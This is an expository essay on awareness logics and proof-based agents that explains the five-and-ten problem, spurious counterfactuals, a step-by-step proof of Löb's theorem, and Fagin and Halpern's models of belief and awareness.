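# Awareness logics and agents that reason about their own actions

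## An agent that can prove what it will do

Awareness logics are formal logics of belief that limit which statements an agent considers, so the agent does not believe everything its beliefs imply. A proof-based agent is a program that picks its action by searching for formal proofs of what each action leads to. The two ideas come from different fields but bear on a common problem. A proof-based agent can prove facts about itself, including what it will do, and in some cases this makes it choose badly. An agent that considered fewer statements might stay uncertain about its own action and choose better. Whether this happens depends on details of proof and belief that a very small example can show.

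### The five-and-ten problem

The example has a five-dollar bill, a ten-dollar bill and an agent that cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, write it as two short programs. The universe, U, pays 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if the agent takes the 10. The agent, A, has the full text of both programs, its own included. (A program can contain a recipe for its own text, by a standard trick called quining, so there is no infinite regress here.)

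A spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A takes the 5 the payoff is x, and if A takes the 10 the payoff is y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Below, a5 and a10 stand for "the agent takes the 5" and "the agent takes the 10", and u0, u5 and u10 stand for "the payoff is 0", "the payoff is 5" and "the payoff is 10".

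Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, A always takes the 5, even though the payoffs are written in a few lines of code and the 10 is the default. It does so because it finds a valid proof that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays nothing. The example interests them because it is unclear how a program should work out the consequences of an action, even when it knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum.

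In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) uses a slightly different agent, which he credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent belongs to a family of decision theories called updateless decision theory (UDT). It looks for a payoff it can prove for each action separately, then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. It has no default action, and it can still end up with the 5.

The agent could treat the universe as a function that returns 10 when given 10, but only after someone has separated the agent from everything else. This is easy from outside the universe, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the separation is most of the difficulty. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar approach, in which the agent looks for proofs about the payoff U gives to an arbitrary program. In a universe that responds only to the action taken, this agent would get the right answers. He sets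 the approach aside because he wants to understand agents that can deduce that another part of the world is a copy of themselves. Such an agent has to reason from "my program outputs 10" and cannot substitute another program for its own.

### Proofs about programs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual rule is modus ponens, which derives q from p and "if p then q". A proof is a finite list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a statement is provable if some proof ends with it. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Fenner (2007) stresses in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* that the axioms and rules depend only on the shape of the statements, not their meaning. A program can therefore check proofs,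 and it can search for them by trying every possible string of text.

Peano arithmetic, the theory that Benson-Tilsen's agent uses, is about whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction. It does not mention programs, but numbers can code text, and a run of a program can be written as a list of states, each following from the last by fixed rules. "A outputs 5" then becomes the claim that some number codes a run of A ending in 5. If A does halt with that output, such a number exists, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by reproducing the finite calculation that confirms it. The calculation is of the same sort as the one for 7 + 5 = 12, but much longer. Fenner states more generally that when a program halts with a certain output, any reasonable theory proves that it does.

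A may be able to prove what it will output before it has finished running, because a proof does not have to follow a program step by step. For example, we can prove that a loop that counts to a billion will stop without doing the counting. Similarly, if a general argument about A's code shows what A will do, its proof may be short enough for A to find. A transcript of the whole run would also be a proof, but A could not find it in time. The run consists largely of A checking candidate proofs, so the transcript is longer than any candidate A checks.

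A theory cannot always prove what a program will do. Fenner describes a program that, when run on its own text, looks for a proof that it will run forever, and halts if it finds one. If it found one, the theory would prove both that the program halts and that it runs forever, so the theory would be inconsistent. If the theory is consistent, then, the program runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does.

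Proofs are also text, so the coding trick works on them too. "Some number codes a proof of p" is itself a statement of arithmetic, usually written □p and read as "p is provable in the theory." □p is a different statement from p, and much of the trouble with agents like A comes from going from one to the other.

### The material conditional

When A looks for a proof of "if I take the 10, the payoff is 10", the "if" is the material conditional of classical logic. The conditional p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. This definition goes back to Philo of Megara, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, and it seems adequate for mathematical proofs. It works badly for claims about what would have happened, because these normally start from something false and so all come out true, as Quine pointed out in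 1950. Its defenders don't use it for such claims either. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes the connective's well-known paradoxes to confusion and cognitive bias, but still places it among indicative conditionals ("if the light is on, she is at home") and apart from counterfactual ones.

An agent choosing between two bills needs the counterfactual kind, because it will leave one bill on the table. Here is how four conditionals fare in the universe U:

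| Conditional | When the agent takes the 5 | When the agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a5 → u5 | true | true |
| a10 → u10 | true | true |
| a5 → u0 | false | true |
| a10 → u0 | true | false |

The agent ought to base its decision on the first two, which hold whatever it does. Each of the last two holds exactly when the agent does not take the action named in it.

The agent can also prove the worthless conditional a10 → u0 if and only if it can prove that it will not take the 10. The theory proves a10 → u10 from the text of U, and it proves that the payoff cannot be both 0 and 10. If it also proves a10 → u0, it therefore proves that the agent does not take the 10. Conversely, if the theory proves that the agent does not take the 10, then a10 → u0 follows because its antecedent is provably false. Such a statement is called a spurious counterfactual, meaning a conditional about an untaken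 action that is provable only because the action is not taken.

Using probabilities instead does not obviously help. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent which gives probability 0 to taking the 10 cannot compute an expected payoff conditional on taking it, since the formula would divide 0 by 0. Philosophers' theories of counterfactuals mostly do not fit either, because they deal with situations that are possible but not actual. For a program with fixed code, it is logically impossible to take the action it does not take, just as it is impossible for 7 + 5 to equal 13.

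### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, or "if p is provable, then p", only when it also proves p. So if the theory is consistent, it does not prove □p → p for every p.

Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin had raised three years earlier, which the logic course *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out. The question is whether a sentence H that amounts to "H is provable" is itself provable. The theorem shows that it is. H is equivalent by construction to □H, so the theory proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H. Without the theorem, either answer would seem consistent, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none.

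Agents like A can run into the same pattern. Suppose arithmetic proves, by reasoning about A's code, that if there were a proof of a5 then A would take the 5. By Löb's theorem, a5 is then provable without further evidence about the bills, and if arithmetic proves only truths, A takes the 5. Whether arithmetic proves the premise depends on how A's code uses the proofs it finds. This is one reason Löb's theorem turns up so often in work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, gives his explanation that it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

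### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

Logicians who study belief usually start from the model of Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded much of the field. An agent's information rules out some possible worlds, or ways the world might be, and leaves others open. The agent believes p if p is true in every world that its information leaves open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* has a homely illustration. There may or may not be a hen in the yard, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she rules out the two worlds without a hen and leaves open the two with one. A hen is present in both, so she knows about the hen. A dog is present in only one, so on the question of the dog she is undecided. (The illustration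 concerns knowledge, but the clause for belief has the same form.)

This makes uncertainty easy to draw, and it has a price. Write Bp for "the agent believes p":

- If Bp and B(p → q), then p and p → q are true in every open world, so q is true in every open world, and Bq.
- If p is a truth of logic, it is true in every world, so it is true in every open one, and Bp.

An agent of this kind believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is called logical omniscience. Changing the set of open worlds doesn't remove it, since both lines hold for any set. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give cases where it causes problems. For example, the security of a code may rest on an adversary's inability to factor a large number, but a logically omniscient adversary already knows the factors. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*,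 grants that the assumption is "obviously mistaken" and that it looks like a grave objection to his approach. More recently, *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes a wider problem than the two lines suggest. Belief and knowledge in such systems also carry over between logically equivalent statements, so an agent who believes one statement believes every rewording of it.

This matters little for Zoe, because she cannot learn about the dog from logic alone. It matters more for the agent A. If A believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic and knows its own code, then omniscience means it believes everything that follows from them, including what its own output will be. Suppose A is going to take the 5. It then believes that it will not take the 10, so it believes a10 → u0, a10 → u5 and a10 → u10. Its conditional beliefs about the 10 no longer give it a reason to prefer either bill.

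### Crippled self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen connected omniscience with the behaviour of proof-based agents in a remark at the end of his paper. His theorems cover only agents that have an oracle that determines whether any given statement is provable, and that know the order in which they will try out possible payoffs. He shows that only one search strategy guarantees these agents the best available payoff in every case, which is to try the highest conceivable payoff first for each action. He regards this as a form of the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it has proved it will not take. Like Fenner's program, an agent with this rule would act contrary to such a proof about itself, so no such proof exists if its theory proves only truths.

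The rule works, but Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He offers his result as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may be unable to avoid crippling their self-knowledge. He is right to be cautious, since a theorem about agents with a known search order falls well short of one about omniscient agents in general, though he adds that the same problem appears in a probabilistic setting. He treats this evidence as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, in which an agent does not automatically believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

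The remark does not imply that an agent without omniscience can keep its self-knowledge and choose well. Demski and Garrabrant warn that omniscience "forces the issue", but that rejecting it does not make the issue go away. In their example, A has a time limit and never reaches countless theorems, so it is far from omniscient. It still takes the 5, because one of the theorems it does reach leads it to the wrong choice.

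So it matters which consequences the agent lacks, and a time limit is a crude way to select them. Awareness logics allow a finer selection because the beliefs that guide an agent include only statements it considers. No published work appears to have built such a logic into a proof-based agent. The nearest is *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which shows that Löb's theorem causes problems for the most popular axioms of knowledge and belief when an agent reasons about itself, and proposes two sets of axioms that avoid these problems. It is an open question whether changing what the agent considers, rather than the axioms, could achieve as much. The agent would not be omniscient, and it would have to know its own code, remain uncertain which bill it will take, and still have only sensible beliefs about what taking each bill would bring.

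## Finding the step where the proof goes wrong

Agent A takes the 5 because of a valid proof with a true conclusion, so the bad choice does not come from an error in the proof. But each line of the proof relies on some principle about what a reasoner can derive, and an agent that is not logically omniscient could do without one or more of these principles. To choose which to give up, we need the whole argument, including its proof of Löb's theorem.

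### Why A takes the 5

In the notation used so far, the two programs in Demski and Garrabrant's example are:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(a5 → payoff is x) and (a10 → payoff is y)",  x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:  return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
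```

There are nine such sentences. If A takes the 5, the true ones are the three with x = 5, because the half about the 10 is true for any y when A does not take the 10. Only one of these three, the sentence s = "(a5 → u5) and (a10 → u0)", has x greater than y. If A takes the 10, the true ones are the three with y = 10, and none of them has x greater than y.

At first sight, then, A could do either. Perhaps s has a proof, so A takes the 5, which makes s true. Or perhaps no sentence with x greater than y has a proof, so A takes the 10. Henkin's question had the same shape, and Löb's theorem settles this case too. The argument starts with what the theory can prove by reading the two programs:

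1. □s → a5. If s has a proof, A finds it and returns 5.
2. a5 → u5. U returns 5 when A does.
3. a5 → not a10. A returns only one number.
4. not a10 → (a10 → u0). A conditional with a false antecedent is true.
5. a5 → s. Line 2 gives the half of s about the 5, and lines 3 and 4 give the half about the 10.
6. □s → s. This joins lines 1 and 5.

By Löb's theorem, line 6 is enough for s to be provable. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

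Line 1 treats A's search as unlimited. A real search might stop before it finds a proof of s, so the argument would need a bounded version of Löb's theorem. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say only that A takes the 5 if it searches for long enough.

A similar argument for the 10 does not work. A takes the 10 only if its search fails, so by line 1 a proof of a10 would lead to a proof that s has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that proved "s has no proof" would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

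Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking does not help A, because the mistake is stable. Experience does not help either, because A never takes the 10 and so never sees a payoff that conflicts with a10 → u0, and taking the 5 makes that conditional true.

### Proving Löb's theorem

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the idea with a joke. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose S is provable. Then we can combine the proof of S with the fact that S is provable to prove "I am Santa Claus". Assuming that whatever is provable is true, I am Santa Claus. We have shown that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is S itself. So we have proved S, which means that S is provable and therefore that I am Santa Claus.

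The proof wrongly assumes that if "I am Santa Claus" is provable, it is true. Arithmetic cannot prove, for every p, that □p (p is provable) implies p. Arbital explains that the axioms don't rule out the number coding the proof being "nonstandard", in which case it would code a proof with infinitely many steps. The theory can prove that □s implies s because A responds to a proof of s by making s true.

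The formal version needs four principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb stated three of them in his 1955 paper, as a modification of more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays introduced in 1939:

- Necessitation: if the theory proves p, it also proves □p. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and the theory can reproduce it.
- Distribution over implication: the theory proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Given proofs of p → q and of p, we can put one after the other and add q by modus ponens.
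- Positive introspection: the theory proves □p → □□p. In other words, the theory can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation. The name comes from the logic of belief, where the same principle means that an agent who believes p believes that it believes p.

The fourth is self-reference. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that, for any property arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Quining lets programs refer to themselves in a similar way.

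The proof continues from line 6 and uses a sentence ψ, which is Arbital's S with s in place of the claim about Santa Claus:

7. ψ ↔ (□ψ → s). Self-reference supplies such a ψ.
8. □(ψ → (□ψ → s)). This is necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 7.
9. □ψ → □(□ψ → s). Distribution, from line 8.
10. □ψ → (□□ψ → □s). Distribution again, applied to the right-hand side of line 9.
11. □ψ → □□ψ. Positive introspection.
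12. □ψ → □s. From lines 10 and 11 by ordinary logic.
13. □ψ → s. From line 12 and the premise □s → s, which is line 6.
14. ψ. Line 13 is the right-hand side of line 7, so ψ follows.
15. □ψ. Necessitation, from line 14.
16. s. From lines 13 and 15 by modus ponens.

Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, gives a version of the proof that a computer can check, built on Paulson's formalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

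The forum post *Löb's Lemma* recommends separating the part of the proof that uses the premise □p → p from the rest. Here, lines 7 to 12 do not use it. They would hold for any sentence in place of s and involve nothing about A or the bills. According to the post, this is because ψ has very little content apart from s, so a proof of ψ amounts to a proof of s. Facts about A enter only at line 13. An agent that can reason about provability in general therefore has most of the proof before it looks at its own code.

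A discussion under the same post addresses the common mistake of applying necessitation to statements we have merely supposed. The rule applies only to statements that the theory has proved. If we could suppose p and move to □p, we would obtain p → □p for every p. The post's counterexample adds to Peano arithmetic the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The enlarged theory trivially proves this assumption, but it does not follow that the enlarged theory proves that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In the argument above, lines 8 and 15 apply necessitation only to statements already proved.

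Arbital also notes that □ need not mean provability. The proof works for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, in any theory with axioms that a program can list and enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. So if an agent's beliefs satisfied the same conditions and the agent could form a sentence like ψ about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem would apply to them too. Replacing proof with another source of belief avoids the problem only if one of the conditions fails.

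A condition removed from a logic's list of principles may still follow from the ones that remain. Provability logic, the modal logic of □, takes Löb's theorem as an axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that positive introspection follows from that axiom and the other rules. Deleting positive introspection but keeping Löb's axiom therefore doesn't change what the logic proves.

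### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in writing A. The 5 is the action A takes when it finds a proof, and the 10 is the default, so the two bills do not have equal standing. Benson-Tilsen's agent, which has no default, treats them alike. His argument that it may take the 5 runs like this:

- The theory proves a5 → u5 from U's code, and therefore proves that this conditional is provable.
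- The agent finds the proof of a5 → u5.
- If a5 is provable, "not a10" is provable, and so a10 → u0 is provable.
- In that case the agent finds the proof of a10 → u0.
- It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So □a5 → a5, and by Löb's theorem the theory proves a5.

Benson-Tilsen marks the two steps in which the agent finds a proof, because they need information about the order of its search. U's code also supplies a proof of a10 → u10. If a5 is provable, the theory proves both a10 → u0 and a10 → u10, and the agent uses whichever it finds first. So it has to know that it would find a proof of a10 → u0 before a proof of any other payoff for the 10, and that the first payoff it would find for the 5 is 5. These two steps cannot always be available. If they were, the agent could prove a10 by the same argument with the bills swapped, and the theory would be inconsistent.

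A fixed order shows how the steps work. Suppose the agent has Benson-Tilsen's oracle for provability, and it asks about possible payoffs one at a time until it gets a yes. For the 5, it asks about a payoff of 5 first. For the 10, it asks about a payoff of 0 first. Both marked steps then follow from its code, and it takes the 5. Now change one thing, so that it asks about a payoff of 10 first for the 10. It gets a yes immediately, because of U's code, and never asks about a10 → u0. It takes the 10. (Benson-Tilsen has a general theorem about which action such an agent takes.)

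With the original order, the argument for the 10 fails. Suppose a10 is provable. The agent still asks first whether a10 → u0 is provable. If it is, the theory is inconsistent, but the theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this out. It therefore cannot show that the agent would go on to find a10 → u10.

Looking for short proofs first helps only when the sensible proofs are shorter than the spurious one. Demski and Garrabrant agree that an agent that does this takes the 10 in the simple universe, where the sensible conditionals have very short proofs. But we could replace U with a program that provably does the same thing but is much harder to analyse. The sensible proofs then become longer while the spurious proof hardly changes, so at some point the spurious proof is the shortest.

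### A valid proof from a bad source

Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, and wrote the post in response to a request to make that idea precise.

Slepnev's agent is given a proof and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do on its own. The agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else. A first attempt fails because the proof would have to describe what the agent does when given that same proof, so it would have to contain its own text, and no proof is long enough to do that. Slepnev therefore adds a program Q that generates the proof, so that the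 proof can refer to Q's output instead.

Suppose the agent receives Q's output, and let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives it to the agent. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. The second half of X is then vacuously true, so X is true. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

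This agent never acts on an invalid proof, and it requires a proof that no alternative has a better outcome. But it is vulnerable because it lets another program choose which valid proof it sees. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent take arbitrary actions, so guaranteeing that a proof searcher returns only valid arguments isn't enough.

Q is designed to search for X, but Slepnev describes how a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. If the branch of the world that pays 10 contains a long computation, the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch, while the natural proof that the other action is best becomes longer. A searcher designed to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to the right action,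 so a good result in one case is weak evidence that an agent reasons well about its options.

### Is the agent just badly written?

We might reply that A is simply a bad program. Its code makes it return 5 when it finds a certain kind of proof, and contains no instruction to pick the larger sum, so we shouldn't be surprised when it returns 5.

This objection is partly right. Not every proof-based agent has to take the 5, as the change in search order showed. But A's rule amounts to "take the 5 if you can prove that it pays more", which looks sensible to anyone who hasn't seen the problem. Slepnev's agent follows a stricter rule and Benson-Tilsen's treats the actions alike, yet both can still choose badly. Even if we accept that we should write a better program, we still have to work out what it should count as the consequence of an action.

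One repair would be to keep only the pairs of payoffs that are correct both for a program that takes the 5 and for a program that takes the 10. Taking the 5 must then pay 5 and taking the 10 must pay 10, so only the right answer is left. But this replaces A with other programs, which is the approach Benson-Tilsen sets aside.

Better programs can still have part of the problem. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one. When it reasons about its own choice, it gets the best outcome it can provably attain. They then use it to find the best action for a different program, which always outputs Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Because the other program provably never outputs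 Med, "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" is provable, so the procedure recommends Med if it considers Med before High.

### Separating the vacuous step from the Löbian steps

Soares and Fallenstein's example uses the vacuous step, from "not a10" to a10 → u0, without Löb's theorem. It is easy to see from the code that the program never outputs Med, and the worthless conditional follows. The example also makes an action look too good, whereas the half of s about the 10 makes an action look too bad. The short forum entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines its subject as low evaluations that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling, so it covers only cases where an action looks too bad.

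Löb's theorem can also determine an action without any vacuous conditional. Consider a program that returns 5 if it finds a proof that it will return 5, and otherwise returns 10. Its code gives □a5 → a5, so by Löb's theorem it returns 5, without considering payoffs. In the forum exchange *Pitfalls with Proofs*, one participant argues that an agent is open to spurious proofs if it is willing, in general, to act on proofs that it will take an action. Another formulation in the exchange requires more, namely that the agent would take the action when presented with the specific proof. For this program, general willingness is enough, because □a5 → a5 is the only premise required for Löb's theorem to apply.

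A's mistake needs both the vacuous step, line 4, and Löb's theorem. Without line 4, the theory could not get from a5 to s, so Löb's theorem would have no premise. Without Löb's theorem, the theory would prove that s is true if it is provable, but this would not give it a proof of s. The theory uses the vacuous step under the assumption a5, and it proves that A takes the 5 and not the 10 only after it has proved s. Benson-Tilsen's version puts the vacuous step inside □, going from □(not a10) to □(a10 → u0), so it needs necessitation and distribution even before it applies Löb's theorem.

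Removing each part also protects the agent differently. An agent without the vacuous step could learn that it will not take the 10 and still not believe that the 10 pays nothing. An agent that keeps the vacuous step but lacks one of the Löbian principles is safe only as long as it does not learn "not a10" in some other way. Demski and Garrabrant note, for example, that something able to predict the agent might tell it the prediction.

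The table gives the whole argument for A, and its last three lines go from s to the action. "Closure under implication" means the theory proves whatever follows by ordinary logic from what it has proved. Distribution is this fact expressed as a statement within the theory.

| Step | Principle it uses | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. □s → a5 | Knowledge of A's code, with an unlimited search | Programs |
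| 2. a5 → u5 | Knowledge of U's code | Programs |
| 3. a5 → not a10 | Knowledge that A has one output | Programs |
| 4. not a10 → (a10 → u0) | Proof of every logical truth | Vacuous step |
| 5. a5 → s | Closure under implication | Premise for Löb's theorem |
| 6. □s → s | Closure under implication | Premise for Löb's theorem |
| 7. ψ ↔ (□ψ → s) | Self-reference | Löbian |
| 8. □(ψ → (□ψ → s)) | Necessitation | Löbian |
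| 9. □ψ → □(□ψ → s) | Distribution over implication | Löbian |
| 10. □ψ → (□□ψ → □s) | Distribution over implication | Löbian |
| 11. □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection | Löbian |
| 12. □ψ → □s | Closure under implication | Löbian |
| 13. □ψ → s | Closure under implication, with line 6 | Löbian |
| 14. ψ | Closure under implication, with line 7 | Löbian |
| 15. □ψ | Necessitation | Löbian |
| 16. s | Closure under implication | Löbian |
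| 17. □s | Necessitation | From s to the action |
| 18. a5 | Closure under implication, with line 1 | From s to the action |
| 19. not a10 | Closure under implication, with line 3 | From s to the action |

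## Choosing an awareness logic

Most steps in the argument for a5 rely on closure principles, which let a reasoner move from statements it accepts to further ones. In an awareness logic, these principles still hold for an agent's implicit beliefs, but they hold for its explicit beliefs only as far as its awareness set allows. The kind of awareness set we choose therefore determines which steps the agent can still take.

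### Fagin and Halpern's models

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, presented three logics for agents that are not logically omniscient. In one of them, the logic of general awareness, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Later authors usually cite the journal version, Fagin and Halpern (1987).

A model in this logic has four parts:

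- a set of possible worlds
- for each world, the set of worlds that the agent's information leaves open there
- for each world, a record of which basic sentences are true in it
- for each world, an awareness set, which can contain any formulas at all

Without the awareness sets, this is Hintikka's model. "Not", "and" and "if" work at each world as they do in classical logic. The operators for belief and awareness work as follows:

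- Bp is true at a world if p is true at every world that is open there.
- Ap is true at a world if p belongs to the awareness set there.
- Xp is true at a world if Bp and Ap are both true there.

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) gives these clauses for knowledge, and *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* (Giordani) gives them for belief. The axioms are those of ordinary belief logic for B, plus one that makes Xp equivalent to "Bp and Ap". No axiom restricts A alone, because the awareness set is arbitrary. Most authors also assume positive introspection for B (if the agent implicitly believes p, it implicitly believes that it does) and negative introspection (if it does not implicitly believe p, it implicitly believes that it does not).

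For example, suppose Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. Let h be "there is a hen in the yard", d be "there is a dog in the yard" and e be "there are eggs in the yard". Her information guarantees that h and e are true but leaves d undecided. There are then two worlds, one with a dog and one without, and she considers both possible, whichever is actual. Her awareness set at both worlds is {h, h → e, d}.

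| Formula | True in both worlds (B) | In the awareness set (A) | Explicitly believed (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | yes | yes | yes |
| h → e | yes | yes | yes |
| e | yes | no | no |
| d | no | yes | no |
| d or not d | yes | no | no |
| not not h | yes | no | no |
| Xh | yes | no | no |

Zoe explicitly believes h and h → e but not e, so her explicit beliefs are not closed under implication. She does not explicitly believe the logical truth "d or not d", or "not not h", which is equivalent to h. She explicitly believes h without explicitly believing that she does. She explicitly believes both h and h → e, but not their conjunction "h and (h → e)", because it is not in the set.

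Zoe does not explicitly believe e because she does not consider it, even though her information settles it. She does consider d, but she does not explicitly believe it because her information leaves it open. An agent choosing between actions should be in Zoe's position with d, because it needs to consider an action to choose it.

Other closure principles survive in a weaker form. If p is a logical truth, then Bp is true, so Xp is true if the agent is aware of p. If Xp and X(p → q) are true, then so are Bp and B(p → q), and therefore Bq. Xq is then true if the agent is aware of q. More generally, the agent explicitly believes anything that follows from its explicit beliefs together, provided it is aware of it. All the agent's explicit beliefs are true in every open world, so as long as at least one world is open, it never explicitly believes both p and "not p".

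Adding e to Zoe's awareness set is therefore enough to make her believe it. She needs no new information, and the model contains no step in which she works it out.

### Kinds of awareness set

Halpern and Rêgo mention two different readings of Ap. It can mean that the agent is familiar with every basic sentence in p, or that the agent can compute within a certain time whether p is true. The logic allows both readings because it puts no conditions on the set, but this also allows sets that are hard to make sense of, such as one that contains "h and d" but not "d and h".

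Giordani lists ten conditions we could impose on the awareness set, each with a corresponding axiom. Four of them together make the set closed under subformulas, which means that whenever it contains a formula, it also contains every formula that is part of it. Zoe's set is not closed because it contains h → e but not e. If it were, she would believe e. In general, an agent whose set is closed is aware of q whenever it is aware of p → q, so Xq follows from Xp and X(p → q).

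The parts of a conditional depend on how we define it. Here p → q is a formula with two immediate parts, p and q. Halpern and Rêgo instead treat it as short for "not p, or q", so "not p" is one of its parts. Under their definition, an agent whose awareness set is closed under subformulas cannot consider p → q without considering "not p". This would matter for an agent that needs to consider what an action leads to without considering the proposition that it won't take that action.

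Eight of Giordani's conditions together make awareness atom-generated, which means that the agent is aware of exactly the formulas built from a certain set of basic sentences. If it is aware of p, it is aware of every basic sentence in p. "Not p" contains the same basic sentences, so the agent is aware of "not p" too. For the same reason, it is aware of "I believe p" and, if it is also aware of q, of p → q and p → not q.

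| Awareness set | Does awareness of p → q bring awareness of q? | Does awareness of p bring awareness of "not p"? | Which consequences of its explicit beliefs does the agent explicitly believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | no | no | only those that are in the set |
| Closed under subformulas | yes | no | those in the set, which include q whenever it explicitly believes p and p → q |
| Atom-generated | yes | yes | all those that use only its own basic sentences |

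An agent with atom-generated awareness is therefore still logically omniscient within its vocabulary. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) opens with an imaginary dinner conversation in which an economist tells a computer scientist that such an agent has limited perception but is perfectly rational, because it reasons flawlessly about whatever it can perceive. The computer scientist accepts this but replies that the general logic can also represent limits on reasoning, because its awareness sets don't have to be atom-generated.

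We can define atom-generated awareness in terms of explicit belief. Given the assumptions about introspection, Ap is equivalent to "Xp or X(not Xp)". Suppose the agent is aware of p. If it implicitly believes p, then Xp is true. If it doesn't, it implicitly believes that it doesn't implicitly believe p, and so it implicitly believes "not Xp". It is also aware of "not Xp", which contains the same basic sentences as p, so X(not Xp) is true. Conversely, explicitly believing either p or "not Xp" requires awareness of the basic sentences in p, and an agent aware of those is aware of p.

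Giordani's other two conditions require the agent to be aware of the same formulas at every world it considers possible as at the world it is in, so it implicitly believes the truth about which formulas it is aware of.

### Believing a theorem as soon as one considers it

Giordani objects to defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. Suppose someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether a statement follows from them. They are aware of the statement, and if it is a theorem, they also implicitly believe it. The definition then implies that they already explicitly believe it, even though they are still looking for a proof.

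Giordani's other example is Law V, an axiom that Gottlob Frege accepted before it turned out to lead to a contradiction. If at least one world is open, nobody can explicitly believe a contradictory statement, so Frege never believed Law V. If no world is open, Frege implicitly believed everything, and he would have explicitly believed the negation of Law V as soon as he considered it.

A related complaint is that implicit beliefs in these models don't have to follow from explicit ones, though that is how we usually think of them. Giordani shows that an agent can implicitly believe a basic sentence that it isn't aware of and that has no connection with anything it explicitly believes. Zoe, for example, would implicitly believe e even if her awareness set were empty.

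Giordani proposes starting from a database of statements that the agent actively holds true. The agent explicitly believes what is in the database and implicitly believes what follows from it. The person looking for a proof can then consider a theorem without believing it, and Frege can believe Law V. This matches ordinary usage better but is less useful for designing an agent. Apart from a few basic requirements, the database can include any selection of its own consequences, so the logic does not explain why an agent has drawn one conclusion and not another.

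Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, keep awareness and change the definition less. They consider two students who have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof uses three premises: two sides are equal, two angles add up to 60 degrees, and angles opposite equal sides are equal. Both students implicitly know all three, because they have learned the relevant geometry. But one isn't thinking of the rule about exterior angles, so she never arrives at the premise about 60 degrees. She is aware of the conclusion only because the exam question contains it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she still explicitly knows the answer.

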